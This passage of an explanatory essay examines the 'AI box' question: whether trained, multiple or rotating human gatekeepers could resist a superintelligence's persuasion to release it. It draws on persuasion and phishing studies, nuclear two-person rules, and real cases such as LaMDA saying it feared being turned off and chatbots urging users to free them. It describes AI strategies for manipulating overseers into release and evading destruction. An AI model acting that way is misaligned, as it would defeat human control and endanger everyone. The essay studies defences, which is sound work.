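A laboratory could choose someone stubborn as its gatekeeper, warn him about the AI, rehearse the likely appeals with him, and give him a single rule, never to release it. *Shut up and do the impossible!* quotes a forum user who objected that they could type "No" every few minutes for two hours while reading other web pages. Tom wouldn't have to be clever or win any arguments to do this. If this worked, premise (3) would be false for him, because no message would move him to open the box.

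### Ignoring arguments one can't answer

The blogger Scott Alexander defended a policy of this kind in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2013). A friend in business had complained to him that job applicants lacked the basic skill of accepting the conclusion of a valid argument. Alexander came to think that refusing to accept it was often sensible. When he was young, he found Immanuel Velikovsky's rewriting of ancient history obviously right, then found the rebuttals obviously right, and then was won back by the replies to the rebuttals. He concluded that a skilled arguer could convince him of almost anything in a field he didn't know well, so he shouldn't act on such arguments just because he couldn't answer them.

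An argument is worth less if the speaker could have argued the opposite just as well, and Bayes's rule shows how much less. Suppose Tom thinks there is a 10% chance that releasing the AI would be safe. A colleague argues that it would be, and Tom can't find a flaw. If the colleague could produce an argument that good 90% of the time when the conclusion was true and 30% of the time when it was false, Tom should raise his estimate to

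(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.3) = 25%.

A superintelligence might produce a convincing argument 99% of the time when the conclusion was true and 98% of the time when it was false. If Tom was 10% confident in the conclusion beforehand, hearing such an argument should raise his confidence only to 10.1%. Unlike most defences, this one gets stronger as the AI gets smarter.

The AI could reply that the laboratory also persuaded Tom, when it told him that the AI was dangerous, and ask why he should trust that argument and ignore this one. A good answer is that the laboratory can still open a closed box next year, but probably can't get a superintelligence back once it is out. The AI might then point out that patients who die this year won't come back either. That is true, and if the AI is honest, Tom's policy means that some patients will die who could have been saved.

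### Believing the AI and still refusing

Yudkowsky's rules let the gatekeeper resist by "simple refusal to be convinced", but Tom could also be convinced that the AI is probably right and still leave the box shut. Similarly, a bank clerk may feel sure that a customer owns the account and has lost her handbag, and still refuse to give her money without identification. The clerk knows that the bank made the rule because some thieves are convincing.

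Refusing to believe the AI and refusing to release it are separate defences, and experiments that measure opinions test only the first. This distinction supports the critics' case, because AI has so far been better at changing what people think than what they do.

But when the clerk follows the rule, the worst that can happen is that an honest customer goes home without her money. If Tom believes the AI, he thinks following the rule is killing his sister. People do break promises when they think a life depends on it, and we often admire them. So the more Tom believes is at stake, the harder it will be for him to keep refusing.

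It would help if Tom accepted before his first day that the AI may well convince him to let it out at some point, and decided to treat being convinced as a reason to go home and tell his manager. A gatekeeper who expects to remain unconvinced has no plan for what to do if he changes his mind.

### Warnings and vaccines

The best-known way to train people against persuasion is inoculation, which the psychologist William McGuire developed in 1961. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) explains that the trainer exposes people to a weakened version of an argument so that they build defences against the full one. The paper also cites a 2010 meta-analysis, which found that the protection extends to arguments the training didn't cover. This wider protection matters for a gatekeeper because a laboratory can't predict every argument a superintelligence might make.

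The protection fades, though it isn't clear how fast. Most of the 42 studies in the meta-analysis *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation* measured the effect immediately after the training. *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* reports five experiments with 11,759 people, in which inoculation by text or video could still work after a month, while the effect of games seemed to wear off faster. *Inoculating against the spread of Islamophobic and radical-Islamist disinformation* describes an earlier experiment in which the benefit of a 15-minute game was gone after two months, but lasted three months if people were tested repeatedly.

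A laboratory could cope with this by retraining Tom every week. A bigger problem is that these studies are mostly about misinformation such as false news, which can't respond to a reader's objections as a superintelligence could.

In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026), 3,208 Americans discussed politics with a chatbot that tried to change their views. Some first read a short warning that chatbots can be instructed to persuade and may present information selectively. The warning reduced how much the chatbot changed people's views by about 48% (95% confidence interval 37% to 59%). Also telling people which side the AI would take made no further detectable difference.

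Warning people about persuasion doesn't always help them resist it. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, had an AI argue against conspiracy theories that people believed. Telling people beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds did not detectably weaken its effect, and neither did presenting the conversation as a debate. The experiment was large enough that it would probably have detected a warning that halved the effect. The only change that made the AI much less persuasive was telling it to argue without facts.

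Costello and colleagues warned people only about what the AI was trying to do, while Orchinik and Rand also warned that it might leave things out. The conspiracy believers also heard good evidence against false beliefs, so they had good reason to change their minds despite the warning. Orchinik and Rand suggest that warnings may work differently for factual beliefs than for political questions, where both sides usually have decent arguments. If so, a boxed AI would do best to make its case with true facts, and a warning might not protect Tom much against those.

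Warnings can also change how people see an AI without changing its influence on them. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) found this with a chatbot that took the user's side in personal matters.

Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Train Yourself as an LLM*, tested something closer to a drill. People played the role of a language model in training, while a control group watched a video about the history of AI. Then an AI asked them to donate to charity, tried to get money out of them for no particular cause, or tried to steer them towards certain hotels. The drill reduced the odds that the AI succeeded by 42%. For example, if the AI persuaded half of the untrained people, it would persuade about 37% of the trained ones. But with only 274 participants, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 1% to 66%.

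In both of these successful experiments, people met the AI soon after the warning or drill, so we don't know how long the benefit lasts. Training also didn't make people immune. If ten gatekeepers could each open the box alone, and training cut each one's chance of giving way from 5% to 2.5%, the AI would still have a 22% chance of getting out.

### Nearly twenty thousand hospital employees

Many employers already train their staff to resist phishing emails, which are meant to get the reader to click a harmful link. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues analysed a randomized trial of this training among 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health. The employer sent each of them a fake phishing email about once a month for eight months. Those who clicked saw a training page, except for a control group, who saw an error message.

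The trained groups clicked on phishing emails only 1.7 percentage points less often than the control group, a reduction of about 9.5% in the odds of clicking. The content of the email mattered far more. Of the people who received a fake notice about vacation policy, 31% fell for it, while fewer than 2% fell for one about an Outlook password. This is bad news for a laboratory that hopes to rely on training its gatekeepers, since a superintelligence should be very good at writing messages as convincing as the vacation notice.

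After eight months, 56% of the employees had clicked at least once. Hundreds had avoided the first seven emails and clicked on the eighth. If each employee had an independent one in ten chance of clicking each month, 57% would click at least once in that time, so these results don't suggest that a small gullible group did most of the clicking. That makes it harder to choose a gatekeeper for stubbornness, because someone who has refused seven times may still give in on the eighth.

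But most of these employees hardly did any training. More than half of the training sessions lasted less than ten seconds, and people completed only 24% of them. Those who completed an interactive lesson had 19% lower odds of clicking later than those who started one but never finished, though they may have been more careful to begin with. Ho and colleagues also describe an earlier study in which training worked no better than emails warning of consequences for failing again. Perhaps most of the benefit of training comes from being reminded. Tom could get a reminder every morning, before he has time to think of the AI as a friendly colleague.

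### One rule instead of a full inbox

Training should work better on a volunteer guarding one AI than phishing training does on hospital staff. A nurse has patients to look after and a full inbox, and she has to click on links to do her job. The gatekeeper knows who is writing to him and has one thing he must never do. His normal work never requires him to grant a request for release, so he can treat any such request as a warning. Phishing training has also worked better on volunteers in laboratory studies, who sometimes spent 15 minutes on the material, than on hospital staff.

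The trial also measured how easily people are fooled, not how easily they are persuaded. The nurse who clicks the link doesn't know she is letting an attacker in, whereas Tom would know he was opening the box. Someone who is easily fooled by a link might still be very hard to talk into breaking a rule.

But unlike a phishing email, the AI can write all day and change its approach when Tom hesitates. Rehearsals may also prepare him for the wrong attack. The gatekeeper who beat Tuxedage in January 2013 said they had known about the weakness he targeted but hadn't prepared for it because they never expected it to matter. Tuxedage doubts that any easy trigger works on everybody, but thinks a difficult one may work on a particular person. A standard course in resisting manipulation would probably not cover such a trigger.

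The only realistic rehearsal would use the boxed AI itself. Some people have suggested giving gatekeepers a release button that looks real but does nothing, much as companies test employees with fake phishing emails. If a gatekeeper pressed it, the laboratory would learn that he had failed, and nobody would get hurt. But the AI might suspect that the button was fake and wait for a better opportunity. And if gatekeepers knew that most buttons were fake, they might press a real one too easily.

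### One sentence to stay alive

*AI box*, a discussion on LessWrong, took up a harder version of the AI-box game that Yudkowsky had once proposed. The gatekeeper can win at any moment by typing "AI DESTROYED", and has told their friends that they will do so as soon as the game starts. The AI player can prepare one sentence, which appears before the gatekeeper can type. Yudkowsky hadn't played this version, but thought he had a decent chance of winning it against someone who believed in boxing, if the stakes were high enough to make him play again.

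Some commenters wrote sentences for the AI, and others said whether they would destroy it. They readily destroyed AIs that begged for their lives, but had more trouble destroying one that offered useful advice and didn't ask for anything. One said they certainly weren't letting it out, but admitted they hadn't destroyed it yet either. Another would have destroyed it anyway, because even considering advice from a hostile superintelligence is risky.

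These answers came from people amusing themselves on a forum, so they aren't good evidence of what would work on a real gatekeeper. But they show that the AI's first sentence only has to make the gatekeeper curious enough to read a second one, not win the AI its release. After that, they are playing something much closer to the original game.

The proponents' best reply to the idea of a trained gatekeeper is that one who destroys the AI at once, as promised, will almost certainly stop it from escaping but will learn nothing from it. An AI that the gatekeeper ignores is just as useless. If he listens, he has to weigh what it tells him, and then it can influence him.

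As a sensible compromise, Tom could read what the AI writes about medicine but end the day's session whenever it mentions its own release. He would lose very little, since nobody built the AI to get its opinion of the box, and he could apply Alexander's policy to the subject of release without giving up the AI's other answers.

The rule would stop open requests, but the AI could help Tom reach the same conclusion by himself. If asked about malaria, it could accurately explain, without mentioning the box, that a vaccine will take nine years with the data it has and about one year with the data in the world's hospitals. By that evening, Tom might be wondering whether people were dying because of the laboratory's policy, and believe the idea was his own.

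### Who can change the rule

A laboratory that hopes to open the box one day can't have a rule that forbids opening it forever. The rule needs an exception or somebody who can change it. An exception gives the AI something to argue about. If the gatekeeper may open the box once the AI is safe, the AI can argue that it is safe now. If he may open it in an emergency, the AI can argue that a new epidemic counts as one.

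The laboratory could avoid this by taking the decision away from Tom. In the *Odyssey*, Odysseus wants to hear the Sirens but expects their song to make him steer towards them, so he has his crew tie him to the mast. A promise not to steer would have been much less reliable. If Tom physically can't open the box, it doesn't matter how badly he wants to. But then the gatekeeper is someone else, perhaps his director, and the AI can still give Tom reasons to pass on to her.

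A gatekeeper who heard the AI's arguments second-hand and could ask other people about them might be harder to persuade. Whether dividing the job this way makes the box much safer depends on how groups respond to persuasion.

The laboratory could also write exceptions that don't depend on anything the AI says. The rule might allow release only after outside engineers had inspected the AI's inner workings and found no sign of dangerous goals, and ninety days had then passed. Tom could then agree with everything the AI wrote and still have no reason to think the rule allowed him to open the box. People would have to choose the tests and judge the results, so persuasion could still matter. But the AI would have to persuade them to change a procedure they had written before they met it, which is probably harder than persuading Tom to make an exception for his sister.

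## Whether several or rotating gatekeepers are harder to persuade

A laboratory that doubts Tom's resolve can instead challenge premise (2) by requiring two colleagues, Maria and Ben, to agree before the box opens. How much harder this makes the AI's task depends mostly on whether the argument that persuades Tom would also persuade them.

### Ways to share the decision

In the AI-box game, one isolated person can release the AI, and many critics think no sensible laboratory would allow that. *The AI Box Box*, a forum post, compares the problem with government, where an executive makes urgent decisions alone but a legislature deliberates on the most important ones. Under its plan, the person who talks with the AI can't release anything. He makes a brief statement to a committee that has never dealt with the AI, and the statement goes no further unless every member agrees that it concerns only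 the research they wanted help with.

The post also proposes replacing these people regularly and drugging them so that they forget what the AI said. The only drug it names is alcohol, which by its own account would make them easier to manipulate.

A more practical proposal is to split a digital key between the gatekeepers so that someone who holds every part but one knows nothing about the whole, however clever they are. Some people would add readers who see the transcripts but never write to the AI, so it can't ask what they care about or notice when they hesitate. A reader could follow one line of argument and delay release until somebody had answered it. A compulsory wait would give everyone time to reconsider, and replacing gatekeepers regularly would keep them from growing fond of the AI.

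### Three gatekeepers and one argument

Suppose the AI has a 30% chance of persuading each of three gatekeepers, and their weaknesses are independent. If all three must agree, the chance that the box opens is

0.3³ = 2.7%.

If any one of them can open it alone, the chance is

1 − 0.7³ ≈ 66%.

So the same three people can be much safer than Tom alone or more than twice as dangerous, depending on the rule.

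Now suppose that in a fifth of cases there is an argument that works on everyone, and that in the other cases each gatekeeper has a 12.5% chance of giving way. Each person's overall chance is still 30%, because 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125 = 0.3. But the chance that all three agree is now

0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125³ ≈ 20%.

| Rule for opening the box | Independent weaknesses | An argument that works on everyone in a fifth of cases |
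|---|---|---|
| Any one of three can open it | 66% | 46% |
| All three must agree | 2.7% | 20% |
| All ten must agree | 0.0006% | 20% |

A laboratory that tested its gatekeepers one at a time would measure 30% in both situations, so it couldn't tell them apart. In the second situation, hiring seven more gatekeepers would barely help.

Requiring unanimity also helps less when each gatekeeper is easy to persuade. If a superintelligence had a 90% chance of persuading each of three independent gatekeepers, it would persuade all three about 73% of the time. The strong claim puts the chance at 100% for every gatekeeper, so if it is true, the number of gatekeepers doesn't matter. Unanimity is mainly an answer to the middle claim, which depends on one person's consent being enough.

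### How alike people's weaknesses are

Some proponents think that extra gatekeepers would barely raise an already low barrier, because to a superintelligence a human brain is a system of causes and effects, and a committee is just several similar systems. Critics can answer that no human argument has ever persuaded everyone on a question like whether God exists, even after centuries of debate. A superintelligence might find better arguments, however.

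Trials of personalized political messages count against the critics' claim that several or rotating gatekeepers would be harder to persuade. If the same messages tend to move different kinds of people, one good argument might persuade each gatekeeper.

Even if the same argument is the most persuasive one for every gatekeeper, each of them might still resist it. If three hospital employees each had an independent 31% chance of falling for the phishing trial's vacation notice, all three would fall for it only 3% of the time.

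Proponents often explain that a gatekeeper would give way because the AI had found what matters to him in particular, such as a cure for his sister. But that promise won't mean as much to other gatekeepers. If all of them must agree to open the box, the AI would have to find something different to persuade each one. A superintelligence might manage this, but showing how it could persuade one gatekeeper doesn't show that it could persuade them all.

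A better reason to expect the gatekeepers to give way together is that they are in the same situation. They work for the same laboratory, have read the same briefing, and expect to open the box one day. An epidemic would give all three a new reason to release the AI at the same time. If release were safe, a good argument for it should persuade all of them, so a false argument that looked just as good probably would too.

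A compulsory wait should help when the gatekeepers' shared weakness is temporary, such as panic over the epidemic, but it won't help against an argument that still looks right three months later.

*Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (2017) said that nobody had yet explored countermeasures to the tactics used in AI-box games. Researchers could at least measure how often gatekeepers give in together. They could have an AI make the same kind of request to thirty groups of three, with each person deciding privately, and count the groups in which all three agreed. If each person had a 30% chance of agreeing, independently of the others, there would be three or more unanimous groups only about 5% of the time. If a fifth of cases involved an argument that worked on everyone, there would be three or more about 96% of the time. The result would be much better than a guess, though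 it would apply only to the AI tested.

### Two keys for a missile

Armed forces have relied on shared control of nuclear weapons for decades. *Two-man rule*, from The President and the Bomb, explains that the rule exists to stop a lone person from doing anything incorrect or unauthorized to a weapon. American missile silos enforce it with two keys, too far apart for one person to turn both at once. The nuclear-security researcher Matthew Bunn writes in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (2004) that two people routinely handle nuclear weapons together, and that Russia's guards for its weapons use three.

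No nuclear weapon has ever gone off without authorization, but nobody knows how much the two-person rule contributed to that record. The crews also never had to resist persuasion by a superintelligence.

Missile crews also have a different job from gatekeepers. The US Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety* states that a weapon must always detonate on its target when the president authorizes it, and never otherwise. A crew therefore checks whether an order is genuine, not whether it is wise. Gatekeepers who have to decide whether release is wise are much more open to argument. A laboratory could follow the missile crews' procedure more closely by having gatekeepers check only that outside engineers had approved the release.

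The second gatekeeper also has to understand what the first is doing. US Air Force rules require each member of a two-person team to be able to detect an incorrect act promptly. If one gatekeeper can't follow the AI's reasoning and relies on the other to explain it, both approvals rest on one person's judgment.

### The submarine and the bank

The best-known case of a second officer preventing disaster occurred on the Soviet submarine B-59 during the Cuban Missile Crisis. The National Security Archive (2022) has collected conflicting accounts of it. On the night of 27 October 1962, the submarine surfaced among American ships and planes, which shone searchlights and fired close by. Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another submarine, said that Captain Valentin Savitsky thought war had begun, ordered a dive, and called for the nuclear torpedo. A signalling officer was blocking the narrow stairway,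 so Savitsky couldn't get below at once. Vasily Arkhipov, the brigade's chief of staff, saw that the Americans were signalling rather than attacking, and calmed him down. The order never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo.

Vadim Orlov, who was on board, gives a different account in Mozgovoi's *The Cuban Samba of the Quartet of Foxtrots* (2002). Orlov says the captain controlled his anger, consulted Arkhipov and the political officer, and decided to surface. Arkhipov's only public account leaves out his own role.

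Two other officers would have had to confirm an order to fire, according to Svetlana Savranskaya of the National Security Archive. But nobody had to refuse in either version. A colleague's advice seems to have helped before that point, and in Ketov's version a delay of a few moments helped too. Arkhipov also helped because he was watching the Americans himself instead of relying on the captain's description. Gatekeepers who learn about the AI only from the AI, or from each other, don't have that advantage.

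In *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, Bunn and Sagan describe how shared control failed in a 2004 robbery of the Northern Bank in Northern Ireland. Two managers had to work together to open the vault, and the thieves got £26 million by kidnapping both managers' families. A boxed AI can't kidnap anyone, but the robbery shows that one kind of pressure can work on two people at once.

The 1984 assassination of the Indian prime minister Indira Gandhi is closer to persuasion. Two of her Sikh bodyguards killed her together, months after she had sent troops against Sikh separatists in the Golden Temple. A second bodyguard should make a leader safer if the guards' loyalties fail independently, but these two apparently had the same reason to turn on her.

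In one database that Bunn and Sagan cite, about 10% of the crimes involved several insiders, which seems to be more than experts expect. In a survey of nuclear-security specialists, most considered a single insider a highly credible threat, but none said the same of a group. The 10% figure doesn't measure how often two-person rules fail, since many of those crimes may have needed only one insider.

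### When gatekeepers talk to each other

Once the AI has persuaded Tom, he can try to persuade Maria. He can talk to her in person, while the AI can only send text, and she has eaten lunch with him for three years. He also believes what he is telling her. The committee in *The AI Box Box* would hear only a brief statement, which limits what he can pass on, but a brief statement from a trusted colleague may be more persuasive than a long one from a machine.

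In *Opinions and Social Pressure* (1955), the psychologist Solomon Asch measured how far people give in to a group. He asked people to say which of three lines matched a fourth, after actors posing as other participants had given the same wrong answer. One actor had almost no influence. People gave the wrong answer 13.6% of the time with two actors and 31.8% of the time with three.

If each of three gatekeepers has an independent 30% chance of giving way to the AI, there is an 18.9% chance that exactly two will give way and the third will refuse. If the third then gives in to the other two as often as Asch's participants did, the risk that all three give way rises from 2.7% to 5.3%. If two persuaded colleagues always win over the third, it rises to 21.6%, slightly more than in the example with an argument that works on everyone.

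Judging lines is a trivial task, and a gatekeeper has much more reason to stand firm. Juries face more serious decisions. Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel found in *The American Jury* (1966) that the first-vote majority prevailed in about nine cases out of ten, and that only about one jury in twenty failed to agree. But jurors are under pressure to reach a verdict, whereas gatekeepers can leave the box shut without agreeing. A laboratory could also have them vote in secret before any discussion and treat a single refusal as final.

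Gatekeepers can also come under pressure from outside the laboratory. *Interstellar communication. IX. Message decontamination is impossible* (2018) imagines an AI that arrives in a message from aliens and promises to cure cancer. The paper suggests that a cult might form around this promise, and that most of the public might come to favour releasing the AI. All the gatekeepers would then face the same demand from their families and neighbours. This is much less likely if the laboratory keeps the AI's promises secret.

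Colleagues can also become careless because they rely on each other. The political scientist Scott Sagan warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that adding guards at nuclear sites can backfire. Bunn and Sagan describe how, before the 2009 shooting at Fort Hood, a US Army base, two offices of an FBI-led task force each thought the other was monitoring the gunman's messages, and neither was.

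Bunn's reply to Sagan shows that the benefit of adding guards depends heavily on how much each new guard reduces the others' effectiveness. In Sagan's illustration, a lone guard is 75% effective, and each extra guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Two guards together are then 84% effective, three are 83%, and six are useless. Bunn instead assumed that each new guard lowers the others' effectiveness by 15% of its current value. Combined effectiveness then rises to about 92% with five guards and declines only slowly after that. He points out that no public data show which assumption is right.

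Three gatekeepers who must all agree to a release can become much more careless and still be safer than Tom alone. If their weaknesses stayed independent, each one's chance of giving way would have to rise from 30% to about 67% before the group lost its advantage.

Several gatekeepers can also warn each other, and even an AI colleague seems to help. In the decision experiment by Wachowiak and colleagues, a second AI adviser cut the rate of successful manipulation from 65% to 30%.

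### New people every month

Rotation is meant to keep the AI from using a year of good advice to win Tom's trust. But if gatekeepers serve for a month each, the AI can try to persuade twelve people a year. Suppose each works alone, and the AI would have a 30% chance of persuading Tom over a full year. Rotation then makes the box safer only if the AI's chance of persuading each newcomer is below about 2.9%, roughly a tenth of its chance with Tom.

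Nobody knows whether replacing the gatekeeper every month is much safer than replacing them every year. It might be if the AI depends on trust that takes many months to build. But if it depends on a good argument that it can make on the first day, monthly rotation lets it try that argument on twelve people a year instead of one.

A laboratory that rotates its gatekeepers also needs more of them. *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* describes it as an advantage that only a few people need to deal with the AI, because the laboratory can screen and train them carefully. Bunn warns that hiring many guards quickly can lead to weaker background checks and less training. A laboratory that needs many gatekeepers may also have to accept people it would have rejected if it needed only one.

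Experienced gatekeepers may also have learned to distrust the AI, as people in the quiz experiment seem to have done after catching Claude arguing for a wrong answer. If Tom catches the boxed AI in a lie and leaves at the end of the month, his replacement needs to hear about it.

Rotating gatekeepers works much better if release also requires them to agree unanimously. If three new gatekeepers serve each month, and each has an independent 3% chance of being persuaded, the risk that all three agree to release the AI at some point in a year is about 0.03%. But if the AI also has a 1% chance each month of finding an argument that persuades everyone, the yearly risk is about 11%, however many people have to agree.

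## Real cases of people acting on an AI system's behalf

Some people have already harmed their own interests by taking the side of an AI that was far from superhuman. Proponents argue that if a chatbot can cause this by accident, a superintelligence could do it on purpose. But these people are a few among a very large number of users, and none of them had the job of keeping an AI in a box.

### A Google engineer and LaMDA

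In autumn 2021, Blake Lemoine, a senior software engineer at Google, began talking with LaMDA, a chatbot the company was developing. According to BigDATAwire's *Google Suspends Senior Engineer After He Claims LaMDA is Sentient* (2022), he was testing it for hate speech and grew concerned when it talked about its rights and personhood. He argued to Google in writing that LaMDA was sentient, meaning it could feel. *LaMDA Comes Alive?*, a news summary, describes a transcript in which the chatbot says it believes it is a person and is afraid of being turned off.

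Google investigated Lemoine's claim that LaMDA was sentient and told him that there was no evidence for it and plenty against it. Lemoine invited a lawyer to represent LaMDA and spoke to a representative of the House Judiciary Committee about what he considered Google's unethical conduct. In early June 2022, Google put him on paid leave for breaking its confidentiality policy. According to the Washington Post, quoted in Slashdot's *The Google Engineer Who Thinks the Company's AI Has Come to Life*, before losing access to his work account he wrote to a mailing list of 200 people that LaMDA was sentient and asked them to "take care of it well in my absence." Nobody replied. Google had fired him by the end of July, when Prater (2022), in *Google’s AI chatbot*, reported that he was still making his claims.

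Lemoine later said that LaMDA had asked him to find a lawyer and that he had only made the introduction (Lodewick, 2022, *Google's suspended AI engineer corrects the record*). If so, he risked his job to carry out a request from an AI. But a language model tends to continue whatever subject its user raises, so LaMDA may have asked for a lawyer because Lemoine kept talking to it about its rights.

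Of the people in these cases, Lemoine was the most like a gatekeeper. He worked for the developer and had been talking with the AI for months as part of his job. He told the Post that if he hadn't known exactly what LaMDA was, he would have taken it for a seven- or eight-year-old who happened to know physics. So he knew what it was and still believed it was sentient. A laboratory therefore can't assume that all its technical staff would make safe gatekeepers. Most of them probably would, since Kahn (2022), in *A.I. experts say the Google researcher’s claim that his chatbot became ‘sentient’*, found AI researchers nearly unanimous that Lemoine was wrong.

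Lemoine also broke a rule that he must have known about, which is a bad sign for a laboratory that relies on rules to contain an AI. But finding somebody a lawyer is a lawful way to help them, and many people who would do that for an AI would never secretly connect it to the internet. Lemoine couldn't release LaMDA by himself, so his employer was able to overrule him. We don't know what he would have done if he could have released it.

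### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT for most users. Within hours, people were protesting online. One student told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the new model was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". OpenAI had restored GPT-4o for paying users by 13 August.

Many of the protesters were acting for themselves as much as for the AI. In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) analysed 1,482 English posts from 381 accounts. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13% came from people who depended on it for things like work. Roughly two-thirds expressed neither. Posts that complained about losing a choice were almost twice as likely as others to mention rights, but mostly customers' rights to pick the model they were paying for.

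OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 January that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, because only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) estimates in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that this could be about 100,000 people. Users flooded the live chat of a podcast with Altman as a guest, and some tried to build their own copies of the model. Small (2026) reports in *OpenAI Just Killed the ChatGPT Model* that more than 21,000 people had signed a petition by 17 February. OpenAI still retired the model on schedule.

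The campaign to save GPT-4o has continued without success. The Chinese technology outlet 量子位 reported in *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026) that about thirty people brought hundreds of paper cranes to a vigil at OpenAI's headquarters on 28 February. By 11 October, the petition had 23,930 signatures. *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6* (Blake, 2026) reports that users complained again when OpenAI announced the retirement of GPT-5.6 in November.

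*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) tracks the campaign from August 2025 to March 2026 through 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts. Of the posts that made a specific demand, 46% wanted OpenAI to explain itself or take responsibility, and 42% wanted access to GPT-4o. About 12% made claims about rights and welfare, but this category combines users' rights with the AI's, so it doesn't show how many people were protesting for GPT-4o's own sake. Wu used GPT-4o mini to sort the posts and hasn't yet finished checking how reliable the sorting is.

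The demand closest to release was for OpenAI to publish GPT-4o's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anybody with enough computing power could then run it, and OpenAI could never take it back. A coalition led by an Austrian digital-rights group asked for this in July 2026, because OpenAI itself had rated the model low-risk for cyberattacks, biological threats and acting autonomously. That is a reasonable argument about GPT-4o, but it wouldn't apply to a superintelligence. An earlier petition for open weights had 472 signatures by October, about 2% of the main petition's total. Most of the people who wanted GPT-4o back apparently hadn't heard of the open-weights petition or didn't care enough to sign it.

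OpenAI gave in within a week in 2025 but has held out since early 2026. Giving in was easy in 2025, because the company only had to keep selling GPT-4o, which some customers preferred. By 2026 it had made its newer models warmer, and it faced lawsuits alleging that GPT-4o was involved in several deaths. A company would presumably resist harder if it thought the model was dangerous to everyone.

The protests are more relevant to an AI that millions of people had used before its developer decided to box it than to one that had always been boxed, which would have no fans to campaign for it. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) mentions a researcher's warning that a model built to be emotionally responsive can lead its users to oppose its retirement. The model wouldn't have to plan this, or even know that its developer was about to retire it.

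### Users who believed a chatbot was trapped

A few people have gone much further than signing a petition. In March 2026, the father of Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old from Florida, sued Google over his son's death. According to the lawsuit, Gavalas came to believe that Google's chatbot Gemini was his conscious wife and was trapped in a warehouse near Miami's airport (O'Brien, 2026, *Google Gemini was a deadly ‘AI wife’ for this 36-year-old*). In late September 2025, he went there with knives and tactical gear to intercept a truck, which never came. He died by suicide a few days later.

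ABA Journal's *Google's AI platform incited man’s death by suicide and ‘mass casualty' attempt* quotes a complaint alleging that Gemini had convinced a man named Gavalas that he was chosen to lead a war to free it from digital captivity. Google replied that Gemini had told Gavalas it was an AI and had repeatedly referred him to a crisis line.

Another lawsuit, Fox v. OpenAI, uses almost the same language as the box argument. The complaint alleges that ChatGPT led a man called Joe Ceccanti to believe that it was a sentient being who could control the world if he could "free her" from "her box". *YES! YES! I absolutely love this insight!* (2026), a study of how chatbots flatter their users, quotes the complaint and suggests that users like him may have raised the subject of sentience themselves after seeing it discussed in the media.

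These are allegations by grieving families, and their lawyers chose which messages to quote. But researchers have found similar beliefs in the full chat logs of other users. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) covers 391,562 messages from 19 people whose conversations with chatbots had harmed them. All 19 treated the chatbot as sentient, and in all but one of the logs it claimed to have feelings or otherwise presented itself as sentient. Many feared the company would erase their chatbot. One user came to believe that OpenAI was committing genocide against AIs, wrote about killing its employees, and died by suicide.

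Moore and colleagues left out logs that showed no sign of delusion, so it isn't surprising that all the remaining users held delusional beliefs. Their data can't be used to estimate how common such beliefs are, but they give some idea of how the beliefs grow. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was about four times as likely as usual to claim or imply sentience within its next three messages. This looks more like agreement with the user than a plan to escape.

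Critics can say that the users partly persuaded themselves, so these cases are weak evidence of how well an AI could persuade somebody who didn't want to believe it. Proponents can answer that a superintelligence would notice what its gatekeeper was ready to believe and deliberately encourage that belief. Both points seem right, and together they suggest that a gatekeeper is most vulnerable to persuasion if he already half believes that the AI is a prisoner.

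### A few people among a hundred million

With enough users, even very rare behaviour will produce many news stories. If a hundred million people use a chatbot every day and one in a million would commit a serious crime for it, there are a hundred such people. But a laboratory that picked ten gatekeepers at random would have only a 1 in 100,000 chance of including one of them. The Decoder reports that a support group has collected roughly 300 cases of delusions related to chatbots, most of them involving GPT-4o. That is about three per million if there are a hundred million daily users, although many cases surely go unreported.

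The rate would probably be higher among people who talk with an AI as much as a gatekeeper like Tom does. About a quarter of the roughly 100,000 people who still chose GPT-4o each day would have signed the main petition if every signer had come from that group. The real share must be lower, because some signers had stopped using it or never used it daily. The daily users had stayed with GPT-4o because they liked it, whereas a laboratory would choose Tom for other reasons. Signing a petition takes a minute, and only about thirty people came to the vigil, though most of the others presumably lived too far from San Francisco to go.

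Selection is less of a problem in Lemoine's case, because far fewer people could talk with LaMDA in 2022 than can talk with ChatGPT now. If the 200 people on his mailing list had all spent as much time with LaMDA as he had, and only he took its side, the rate would be one in 200. A group of ten gatekeepers, each able to open the box alone, would then have about a 5% chance of including somebody like him. This is a rough guess, since most people on the list had probably spent much less time with LaMDA, and many people who weren't on it may have spent as much. But a 5% chance is too high for a laboratory to ignore, especially as LaMDA was a weak system by today's standards.

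### Nobody was guarding a box

Nobody had told these people to refuse an AI's requests, or warned them to expect any. Lemoine was looking for hateful answers, and ChatGPT's users were free to grow fond of it. Gavalas was going through a divorce and had turned to Gemini for comfort. If a laboratory knew that a gatekeeper was going through something similar, it could take them off duty.

These people also couldn't release anything, whereas the middle claim is about someone whose consent is enough for release. The cases show that some people will make sacrifices for an AI, which is part of what the claim requires, but not how often a chosen and trained gatekeeper would do so.

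In 2026, AI models reached external computer systems during tests, but published accounts attribute these incidents to technical causes, such as misconfigured networks, rather than to an AI persuading its guards.

### Opening the box for the AI's own sake

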